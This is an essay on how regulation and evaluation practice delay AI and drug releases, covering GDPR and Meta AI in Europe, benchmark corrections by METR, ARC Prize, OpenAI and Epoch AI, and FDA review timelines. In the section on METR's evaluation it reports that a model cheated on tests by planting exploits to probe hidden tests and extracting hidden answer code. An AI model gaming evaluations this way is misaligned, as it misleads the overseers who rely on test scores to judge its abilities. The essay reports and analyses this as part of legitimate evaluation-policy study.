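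In November 2024 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked a delay by OpenAI to the AI Act, one by Apple to the Digital Markets Act (competition rules for large platforms) and one by Meta to data protection law. None of the AI Act's duties applied until February 2025, so if OpenAI did wait because of the Act, the rules did not yet bind it. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, though its data end before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

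The difference in launch delays between the EU and the UK is more informative than the companies' explanations, because both apply much the same data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. This is plausible, but the EU also has 24 official languages and competition rules that the UK did not share, so enforcement may not fully explain the difference.

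Delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. European users lacked access to several models that American companies gave only to selected partners, including Claude Mythos, and GovAI suggests that US national security concerns may now be the greater barrier. The study would miss some delays of this kind because it compares European launches with US launches, so a model that the US government holds back everywhere does not count as late in Europe.

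The study has not been formally peer reviewed, and it covers four American companies. It counts models, so it would not necessarily include a late feature such as Google's AI-written search summaries, which CEPA found in Washington but not in Brussels. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. The study does not estimate the rules' effect on people's privacy, so it cannot show whether the delays were worth it.

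### Meta AI and the Irish regulator

Meta AI, the assistant built into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, first appeared in the United States in September 2023. In the spring of 2024 Meta told its European users that, from 26 June, it would train its models on public posts and comments by adults. It relied on "legitimate interests" instead of asking for consent. This ground in the GDPR allows a company to use personal data unless the interests of the people concerned outweigh its own. Meta gave users a form for objecting. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries.

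Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Dublin. On 14 June both announced that the training was on hold. The regulator welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", while Meta said it was disappointed by the regulator's request for a delay and that the authorities had known of its plans since March. Meta also said that without European data it could offer only a second-rate product, so it would not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being.

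In September the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, when companies may use personal data to train AI models. The GDPR gives the Board eight weeks to answer such a request, and six more if it is complex. No time limit applied to the regulator's own talks with Meta. The Board replied in December that legitimate interests could be a valid ground, but that regulators would have to judge each case. Six months after the pause, Meta therefore had a test to meet but still could not tell whether it would pass.

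Meta AI reached the EU on 20 March 2025, 279 days after the pause began. It offered only text chat at first, and Meta said the model behind it had not been trained on data from its EU users. Training on European posts began on 27 May, after Meta had given users clearer notices and an easier way to object.

The regulator asked Meta to defer the training but set no date, and it neither approved nor prohibited the training. It had good reasons, since the law was unsettled and a person's data is hard to remove from a model after training. Users also gained from the wait, because Meta's changes gave them a better chance to refuse.

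The assistant that Meta launched in Europe in March 2025 didn't depend on Europeans' data, so the pause in training cannot by itself explain the delay. Meta's stated reason in June 2024, that the product would be second-rate without the data, was a commercial judgement, and the company later launched without it. On this evidence, Meta chose to wait for much of the nine months.

Meta could answer that regulators had questions about the assistant as well as the training. It said that the launch followed almost a year of intensive engagement with European authorities, who may well have asked what happens to people's conversations with a chatbot inside a private messaging app. Because a GDPR fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, a cautious company might treat an unanswered question as a refusal, even though no law requires it to wait for the answer. Neither side has fully disclosed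 what the regulators asked, so it is unclear how much of the delay this explains.

Meta had also paused its training in Britain, after questions from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator. In September 2024 Meta announced that it would resume with a simpler objection form, and in October it launched Meta AI in the UK, five months before it did in the EU. The regulator stressed that it had not approved the training, and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied with the law.

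## When the test itself has to change

Meta had difficulty in Europe partly because regulators had not settled what it had to show. A legislature could try to prevent this by fixing every criterion before a review starts and forbidding changes until it ends, but a test can stop working while a model is under review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its findings on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to its first 20 or so customers.

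### The 50% time horizon

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. A model usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

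Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, or relies on estimates where it has no good measurements. Each model then tries every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, assuming that the probability of success, *p*, falls smoothly as the task length, *t*, increases:

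*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely. With an *h* of 11.3 hours and, for illustration, a *β* of 1, a model would have a 92% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 32% chance of completing a 24-hour one.

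The curve is least reliable for long tasks. The set contains about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

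METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways. If a law allowed the general release of a model only if this horizon was at most 24 hours, Sol would pass or fail depending on how the evaluator treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
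| Run dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given | Fail |

METR's standing rule counts cheating as failure because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But copying doesn't show that the model can't do the task, which is a reason to drop the run instead. Dropping such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it did not do, although breaking into a hidden test suite is a skill that a cybersecurity regulator would want to know about.

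The law would also need a rule for uncertainty. If the whole confidence interval had to lie below 24 hours, Sol would fail even with the runs where it cheated counted as failures. If the authority could refuse a licence only when the whole interval lay above 24 hours, Sol would pass even with those runs dropped.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. An authority bound by the 24-hour rule could not have reasoned this way, because it would have had to base its decision on a number that its own evaluator did not trust.

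Under a ceiling, METR's standing rule of giving no credit for cheating also has a perverse effect, because every detected cheat lowers the measured horizon and makes approval more likely. The rule makes sense for tracking progress. An authority that noticed the problem halfway through Sol's review would have a good reason to change the rule, but an authority that only wanted to keep Sol off the market could give the same reason.

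### Corrections to other tests

METR had already changed its calculation once that year. METR (2026) explains that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the 50% time horizon for the strongest models. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, which lowered recent values by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. METR could fit the corrected curve to its existing results, so no model had to repeat a task. It also published a comparison of the old and new values for all models.

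METR also tried other defensible choices. For example, leaving out the tasks whose text is public cuts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the drop only reflected how much a few tasks can matter. Still, an official who wanted Opus 4.6 to fall under a 10-hour ceiling could have given a respectable reason for using only the private tasks.

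The ARC Prize Foundation, another nonprofit, changed the software around the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of simple games whose rules and goals a model has to work out without instructions. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. According to the technology site The Decoder, the official ranking at first used the same prompt for every model and no custom software, because the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the engineers who had built tools for the task.

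In July, OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that he would accept general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software made for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

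GPT-6 Astra received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize labelled both scores and promised to report both kinds in future, but its announcement gives the new kind only for Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard setup, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

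Using the same setup for every company makes comparisons fairer, but to find out how dangerous a model could be, the evaluator should use the best setup available, because attackers will too.

The other two corrections concern faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public code projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. One problem's tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best model at the time scored 80.9%.

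OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and published no corrected version on which to rescore older models. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The first audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so it was good at finding tests that were too strict but unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. Human reviewers found that 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests that could let incomplete solutions pass.

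Epoch AI instead repaired its test, FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. It had once known of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new version followed on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

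Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. The correction would therefore have had little effect on a licence rule based on rank. But under a rule with a fixed ceiling, a model just below the ceiling on 11 June could have been above it the next day without becoming more capable. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI kept the old version online and rescored a selection of notable earlier models.

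### Signs of a justified change

These cases suggest five signs that a change is justified:

- The evaluator names a defect that others can confirm.
- It writes the new rule before seeing how the rule affects the model under review.
- It rescores earlier systems.
- It publishes the old scores beside the new ones.
- It applies the rule to every comparable applicant.

Rescoring is probably the hardest of these to fake. If models already on the market would also fail under a new rule, the authority has to act against them or explain why it won't. An official who wants to stop one company will prefer not to have the rule applied to the others.

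| Change | Stated defect | Rule fixed before results | Earlier systems rescored | Old and new scores published | Equal application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's March correction | Yes | No | All | Yes | Yes |
| ARC Prize's second setup | Yes | Partly | None in the announcement | Yes, for Astra | Open to all, but settings differ by company |
| OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified | Yes | No | No | No new scores | Recommended to other developers |
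| Epoch AI's new FrontierMath | Yes | Partly | A selection | Yes | Yes |

METR and Epoch AI do best, but METR already had its results when it corrected the curve, and Epoch AI had scores for many models when it began its review. This is normal, because people often find errors by looking at results that seem odd. It is therefore fair to require only that an authority write the new rule before applying it to the pending model, much as a drug company can agree on trial criteria with the FDA in advance.

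ARC Prize's change is harder to judge. Chollet stated his principle before Astra's results appeared, but after OpenAI had shown that the change would help its models. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs were clear. Disclosing them is enough for a public ranking, where readers can see both scores. A licensing authority has to choose one score, and Astra would exceed an 80% ceiling on only one of the two setups.

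METR's handling of Sol also shows most of the signs. The rule on cheating existed beforehand, and METR published the alternative figures. But it published them only for Sol, so readers can't tell from its post how much the alternative scoring would have raised older models' scores.

OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are a poorer example. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the launch post and found that OpenAI had changed five measures after publication, including Astra's hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version and the setup. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should say what changed when they revise one. Without that explanation, readers cannot tell whether a company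 was correcting an error or looking for a better score.

Rescoring takes time, which matters if the review has a deadline. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model, and 32 days passed between Epoch AI's notice and the corrected set, longer than the 30 days the US order allows the government. If only the scoring has changed, an authority can save time by regrading answers it already has. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that it did this in January after finding a fault in its grading of one problem. The authority can also score the pending model under both the old and new rules and go ahead if the result is the same.

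### Secret tests and outside auditors

The main argument against publishing tests is that developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. A ceiling on dangerous abilities would instead tempt developers to train for a low score, which is the strongest argument for keeping the US threshold classified.

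But keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could not check most of FrontierMath's problems, and the errors remained until Epoch AI reviewed the problems itself. Public tests can have undetected mistakes too. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI audited it, though any competent group could have done that audit. A test may also be secret from some companies and not from others. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it.

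Even a well-guarded test may need replacing because its questions can leak. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its unpublished games to the developer's servers. It requires developers to retain no data, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some leakage is possible, so it releases a new version about once a year. An authority that tested models this way would have to replace its questions regularly, even if nobody found an error in them.

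An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret could still publish nearly everything else, including what the test measures, how it treats cheating, what setup it uses and when each of these changed. China's standard gives sample sizes and pass marks without the questions, and Anthropic's jailbreak severity scale has public scoring rules, though the techniques it scores may stay confidential. An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the test before a review begins. This is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character, so an auditor could later confirm that the evaluator had used the same version throughout.

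Independent auditors with access to the secret questions could confirm that a defect was real, rerun older models and report publicly whether the new rule had treated them alike. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its testing policy, but they don't review every result, even though individual results can need review. For example, the policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but Astra's runs cost between $17,332 and $49,791, and the announcement does not explain the exception.

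An auditor also needs the freedom to publish. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation. METR says that it changed no conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An auditor of a government's test would need to be free to publish without the government's approval, except where a report would reveal the questions. If the test were classified, the auditors would also need security clearances, which would give the government some control over who checks its work.

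## Drug approval in the United States

On 6 May 2026, while the White House was drafting its order on AI, National Economic Council director Kevin Hassett said on Fox Business that the administration was studying a process that would release new AI systems only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) and Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026) both reported the remark. The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order Trump signed in June does not require AI systems to be proven safe before release.

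Drug approval is at least as useful for studying delay as for studying proof of safety, which is what Hassett had in mind. The FDA has worked under published time goals for more than 30 years, but they cover only some kinds of delay.

### Fees in exchange for time goals

FDA reviews took a median of 29 months in the late 1980s, according to BIO (2026), a trade group for biotechnology companies. BIO also reports that over 70% of new medicines first went on sale abroad, and that almost 60% had been available in another country for more than a year before the FDA approved them. It blames the delays on a shortage of resources at the agency.

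Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA). Drug companies pay fees, which the FDA spends on reviewing their applications, and in return the agency commits to time goals for its reviews. The programme comes up for renewal every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of goals with the industry beforehand.

*PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the FDA's current goals for review times. For a drug with a new active ingredient, or a new biological product such as a vaccine, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to "file" the application, which means accepting it for review. It aims to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months of the end of that period, or about 12 months after the application arrives. For priority applications, which are for products that promise a significant advance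 against a serious disease, it aims to act on 90% within six months of the end of that period, or about eight months after arrival.

The FDA has also promised to keep the company informed during the review. By day 74 it sends a letter with the planned timetable and any problems it noticed at filing. It calls the company about halfway through and holds a meeting near the end, for which it lists in writing the deficiencies its reviewers have found. A company should therefore rarely first learn of an objection on the last day. The US order on AI contains no comparable commitments.

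To "act" on an application means to send a letter that either approves the product or lists its specific deficiencies and, where appropriate, how to fix them. If the FDA misses the goal, the company keeps waiting, whereas under the 1938 law it could have received approval by default. The 90% target also allows one application in ten to run late. If the agency misses its goals, it risks a poor annual report to Congress and a harder negotiation over the next five years of fees.

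The FDA has mostly met its review goals. In its performance report for fiscal 2025, the agency counted 3,691 completed actions on the previous year's submissions and reported reaching the 90% level on all ten goals. It was meeting eight of the ten for 2025 submissions, but many of those reviews were still open.

### Thirty months without a missed goal

The goals letter lets the FDA move the goal date or end the review cycle and begin another. The review clock doesn't pause each time the company answers a question, as it does in Europe.

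| Event | Effect on the time goal |
|---|---|
| FDA refuses to file the application | The normal review does not begin |
| Company submits a major amendment, such as a new safety study | FDA may add three months, once per cycle |
| FDA must inspect a factory the company failed to list | FDA may add three months |
| FDA sends a complete response letter and the company makes minor corrections | New goal, two months from resubmission |
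| FDA sends a complete response letter and the company submits anything more substantial | New goal, six months from resubmission |

The FDA issues a complete response letter when it decides not to approve an application in its present form. The letter ends the review cycle, so the agency has met its goal even if the company has to start gathering evidence again.

A standard application for a new drug can take 30 months even if the FDA meets its deadlines. The agency takes two months to file the application and 13 months to review it, including an extension for a major amendment. It then sends a complete response letter, which the company takes six months to answer. The FDA takes another nine months to review the answer, including a second extension. The total is one month longer than the median that led Congress to act.

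Few reviews go this badly, and the company caused much of the delay in this one. The FDA has also accepted a sensible limit on extensions. Except in rare circumstances, it should extend a review only if the new information could resolve the remaining problems and lead to approval in the same cycle. Such an extension helps the applicant, because the alternative is a complete response letter.

Refusal to file gives the FDA more discretion. A company can insist on a review by having the application "filed over protest", but most companies would do better to give the FDA what it wants. A company that files over protest loses the halfway call and the late meeting, and the FDA will generally neither ask it questions nor read its amendments. If the review ends in a complete response letter, the agency will look at any resubmission "as available resources permit", with no time goal.

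A company can reduce the risk by meeting the agency, usually at least two months before it applies, and getting agreement in the minutes on what a complete application must contain. But part of the work then takes place before any review deadline starts to run.

In August 2026 the FDA published its proposals for 2028 to 2032. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *PDUFA VIII* that the review goals would stay the same, but an outside body would assess how the agency handles the first cycle. The aim is to reduce complete response letters and extensions as well as missed deadlines. The industry's two main trade groups support the plan, which suggests they no longer regard punctuality as the main problem.

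### Agreeing on the trial before it starts

The special protocol assessment is meant to stop the FDA from changing its mind about what a company has to prove, which a time goal does not do. Before a trial begins, the company sends the FDA its protocol, the detailed plan for the trial, with specific questions. The agency has 45 days to reply. If they agree on the critical elements, such as who may enrol, what dose participants get, what the trial measures and how the company will analyse the results, they put the agreement in writing.

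Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agreement may change after testing begins only if the company consents in writing or if the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug decides that a "substantial scientific issue" has come to light since testing began and is essential to judging whether the drug is safe or effective. This restraint resembles the backfit rule for nuclear reactors.

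The FDA's guidance to companies, *Special Protocol Assessment* (2018), gives examples of such an issue. New data may cast doubt on whether the agreed measure means anything for patients. A safety problem may appear in the same class of drugs. Doctors may start to diagnose or treat the disease differently, or the company may have given the FDA false information. The guidance also mentions "a reevaluation or improved understanding" of existing knowledge, which is much looser, because an official who reads old studies differently could claim to understand them better.

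The procedure partly makes up for this looseness. Before deciding, the division director must notify the company in writing, explain the reasons and offer a meeting. If the FDA goes ahead, its letter must set out the data behind the decision, and the company gets a further meeting and can appeal. The agency also commits to looking for other companies whose agreements the same issue might affect, which makes it harder for an official with a grudge to single out one applicant.

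Between 1997 and 2016 the FDA's drug centre made more than 1,000 of these agreements and withdrew fewer than 1% of them. The low rate is reassuring, but the total includes agreements on animal cancer studies and drug shelf life, where science changes less often than in the treatment of disease. Even if the FDA honours an agreement in full, it can still refuse to file the application or reject the drug because of its side effects.

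### The agreement on Vascepa

The best-documented withdrawal concerned Vascepa, a purified fish oil made by Amarin. In July 2012 the FDA approved it for patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The FDA official Curtis Rosebraugh later explained in a court declaration that such patients are treated mainly to prevent pancreatitis. Amarin also wanted to sell the drug to a much larger group, people on statins with moderately high triglycerides, for whom the concern is heart disease. The company and the FDA had agreed on a trial, ANCHOR, that would measure triglycerides, and in 2011 Amarin announced that the drug had lowered them as planned.

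In October 2013 the FDA withdrew the agreement. It no longer considered a fall in triglycerides enough to show that a drug reduces cardiovascular risk in these patients, according to BioCentury's *FDA says Amarin's ANCHOR endpoint no longer sufficient* (2013). Amarin said in a statement reproduced by BiopharmaWatch that the FDA based its decision on three trials, ACCORD-Lipid, AIM-HIGH and HPS2-THRIVE. These trials tested other triglyceride-lowering drugs in patients on statins and failed to show significantly fewer heart attacks and strokes.

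Amarin appealed. In January 2014 the division refused to restore the agreement. BioCentury's *FDA declines to reinstate Vascepa SPA* (2014) reports that Amarin's shares fell 24% in a day. The company then lost appeals at two higher levels, the last being the Office of New Drugs (BioCentury, *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update*). In April 2015 the FDA refused to approve the wider use. It also rejected Amarin's request to put the ANCHOR results on the drug's label, according to the National Law Review. Yet Rosebraugh acknowledged that in 2007 the agency had allowed a summary of a trial with similar measurements on the label of Lovaza, an older triglyceride drug. The three negative trials may explain the difference, since their results came after that decision.

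The FDA had a strong scientific case. Anyone could read the trials it relied on, and patients take such a drug to avoid a heart attack, not to improve a blood test. Amarin later ran a trial that counted heart attacks and strokes directly and found a benefit, and in 2019 the FDA approved Vascepa for reducing that risk. The drug did work for many of these patients, but ANCHOR could not have shown that it prevented heart attacks or strokes.

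The agreement did not protect Amarin, however. The company had run the trial the FDA wanted and got the result the FDA had asked for, and nobody outside the agency ruled on whether the new evidence justified cancelling the agreement. Each appeal goes to the next manager up, and the FDA promises to answer within 30 days. But if that manager wants more information or an expert committee's advice, the answer may be a plan for getting it, and a new 30-day period begins when the information or advice arrives.

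### Moderna's influenza vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused to file Moderna's application for a flu vaccine based on messenger RNA, the technology behind its Covid-19 vaccine. In Moderna's trial of 40,805 adults aged 50 and over, those who got the new vaccine had 26.6% fewer cases of confirmed flu-like illness than those who got a standard-dose flu shot.

Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA centre that reviews vaccines, signed the letter. According to BioSpace's *Moderna’s flu shot crosses FDA finish line, bouncing back from regulatory roadblock*, his reason was that the trial was not "adequate and well-controlled" because the control group had not received the best available standard of care. Moderna replied that the FDA's guidance did not call for this comparison and that the agency had signed off on the trial plan. Dent (2026), in *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initially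 refusing to review it*, quotes the FDA's earlier acceptance of the standard-dose shot and says that the agency's leaders overruled its career scientists.

Prasad's objection had some merit for people over 65. Sanofi already sold a high-dose vaccine for them, so beating the standard dose didn't prove that they would be better off with Moderna's. But the filing stage was an odd time to object. The FDA is supposed to decide at that stage whether an application is complete enough to review, and whether the control group was good enough is one of the main questions for the review itself. The FDA accepted a revised application soon afterwards and approved the vaccine largely on the strength of the same trial, so the trial evidently didn't have a fatal flaw that would have made ten months of review pointless and could have justified the refusal.

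The refusal lasted a few days according to BioSpace and about two weeks according to *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026). BioSpace reports that the FDA reversed its decision after days of strong criticism from the industry. In June the agency's nine outside advisers voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks, and on 5 August the FDA approved the vaccine, now called mFlusiva, for everyone aged 50 and over.

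The terms of the approval took account of Prasad's concern. The FDA gave the vaccine traditional approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over. Accelerated approval lets a company market a product on less direct evidence while it runs another study to confirm the benefit. In this case, the evidence was a separate comparison in which Moderna's vaccine produced more antibodies than Sanofi's high-dose vaccine. ConsumerAffairs' *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine for adults 50 and older* reports that the FDA remained unsure about the vaccine's protection against one strain and its performance in other flu seasons. The agency could have reached this arrangement without first turning the application away.

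Many people suspected a political motive. In August 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, had cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million. Its secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had claimed, contrary to the evidence, that such vaccines fail to protect against respiratory infections. That makes the suspicion reasonable, but it doesn't show why Prasad signed the letter.

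Moderna's combined Covid and flu vaccine has waited longer and attracted less notice. In 2025 the company withdrew its US application after the FDA asked for more evidence that the flu component worked (KSL's *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*). European authorities approved the vaccine in 2026. Because Moderna withdrew the US application itself, the episode doesn't count as a refusal.

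### uniQure's treatment for Huntington's disease

Huntington's is a rare, fatal inherited disease that destroys nerve cells, and no existing treatment slows it. The biotechnology company uniQure has developed a gene therapy, AMT-130, which surgeons deliver once, directly into the brain. In September 2025 the company announced that the therapy had slowed the disease by 75% over three years.

The reliability of that number depends on the comparison group. According to uniQure's (2026) announcement of the application, sixteen patients in the American part of the trial received the therapy and ten had a sham procedure, which imitated the surgery without delivering the treatment. After about a year, four of the ten received the therapy. For the three-year result, uniQure therefore compared treated patients with untreated Huntington's patients from a database, whom it selected by a statistical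 method for their similarity to those in the trial.

Matching of this kind can correct only for recorded differences. People who volunteer for brain surgery may be fitter or more determined than those in a database, and knowing they have had the surgery can affect how they do on tests. But Huntington's progresses over many years, so a one-year comparison among 26 people could easily miss a real effect. A longer sham trial would mean drilling into the skulls of dying patients and leaving them untreated for years.

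uniQure says the FDA had agreed to the protocols and statistical analyses for its gene therapy, AMT-130. In November 2025 the agency told the company that it "no longer agrees" that the data could serve as the primary evidence for an application (BioSpace's *UniQure files for FDA, UK approval of first gene therapy*), and it wanted a new, sham-controlled trial before the company applied. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, told CNBC that the FDA had come under pressure to approve a product that researchers had injected through a hole in the skull, although it had shown no benefit at the end of the randomised period. He didn't name the product, but most observers took him to mean AMT-130.

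Prasad left at the end of April and Makary soon after. In June the FDA reversed itself again and agreed that the three-year data could support an application for accelerated approval. Bell (2026) reports in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA* that some analysts saw this as a sign of more flexible leadership.

The FDA had a respectable argument on both occasions. Any statistician could confirm its doubts about the comparison group, but the agency also accepts, in its draft guidance on gene therapies for small populations, that outside comparison groups are sometimes appropriate. However, uniQure announced no new trial results between November and June. New officials accepted the same three-year data that their predecessors had judged inadequate, so the criterion appears to have depended on who was applying it.

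Press accounts of the dispute mention earlier agreement with the FDA but no special protocol assessment. Without one, the company had little basis for holding the agency to that agreement. In its goals letter, the FDA describes what officials tell companies at ordinary meetings as current thinking, which companies should treat only as recommendations. A special protocol assessment isn't available for a trial that has already begun, so it is of little use to a company that decides halfway through to analyse its results differently.

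uniQure had planned to apply in the first quarter of 2026. It applied on 2 September, five to eight months late, and none of that delay appears on the review clock. Since then the clock has run to the day. The 60-day filing period ended on 1 November, and the next day uniQure announced that the FDA had accepted the application for priority review, with a goal of 1 May 2027, exactly six months on. If the agency acts by then, its statistics will show a review completed on time.

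Approval is far from certain. Later in September uniQure released four-year data that the investment bank Stifel called "weaker than expected", and the shares fell by as much as 38%, according to BioSpace's *UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington’s gene therapy*. The data lend some support to the officials who had wanted better evidence. According to uniQure (2026), the FDA tentatively plans to put the application before an advisory committee. The company will also run a confirmatory trial of about 200 patients, with two thirds receiving the therapy and one third the usual care. The trial will measure how well patients manage everyday life after 36 months, so the main result can't arrive before the end of 2029. If the FDA had required a trial of that length first, patients would have waited at least until then for a decision.

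### Whether the goals made reviews faster or drugs less safe

Drug reviews have very probably become faster since user fees were introduced. The median review used to take 29 months, more than twice the length of today's standard cycle, and the FDA now acts on at least 90% of applications for new drugs within about a year of receiving them. The size of the gain is uncertain because the two figures may cover different periods. The FDA's current goal covers only the time to its first letter, which may be a refusal, whereas BIO does not say when the 29 months end. If they run to final approval, the comparison exaggerates the gain.

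*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, a 2008 article by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the New England Journal of Medicine, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline more often had problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning of serious danger. The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers corrected their figures but kept their conclusion.

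The finding doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, because difficult applications take longer and so tend to pile up near a deadline, and a drug that worried its reviewers is more likely to cause problems whenever they approve it. Drugs approved just after a deadline are a better comparison, since they were also slow cases but weren't rushed to meet it. Still, a reviewer with one unanswered question and a week left will obviously be tempted to let it go. A deadline that allows one extension for a stated reason, as the FDA's does, at least gives that reviewer another choice.

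### The fear of visible harm

The FDA's history gives some support to the critics' argument that officials worry more about the visible victims of a bad approval than the unseen victims of a delay. From the 1980s into the early 2000s, according to *Food and Drug Law and Regulation*, a legal reference book, the debate was mostly about speeding up reviews. Then in the mid-2000s companies withdrew several prominent drugs for safety reasons, and these visible failures shifted critics' attention to safety almost immediately.

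But during those two decades people complained about delay, and Congress acted on the complaints. BIO also attributes the old delays to a shortage of reviewers rather than to fear. An understaffed FDA would have been slow even with fearless reviewers, and drug companies would probably not have agreed to pay for more staff unless they thought understaffing was the problem. The two explanations are hard to separate because the 1992 law brought new money and made slowness visible at the same time.

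The design of the goals is a better test of whether reviewers fear only visible harm, because a complete response letter satisfies a goal just as well as an approval does. A reviewer with only that fear could meet every deadline by turning the drug down. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, some reviewers under time pressure instead approved drugs that needed more work.

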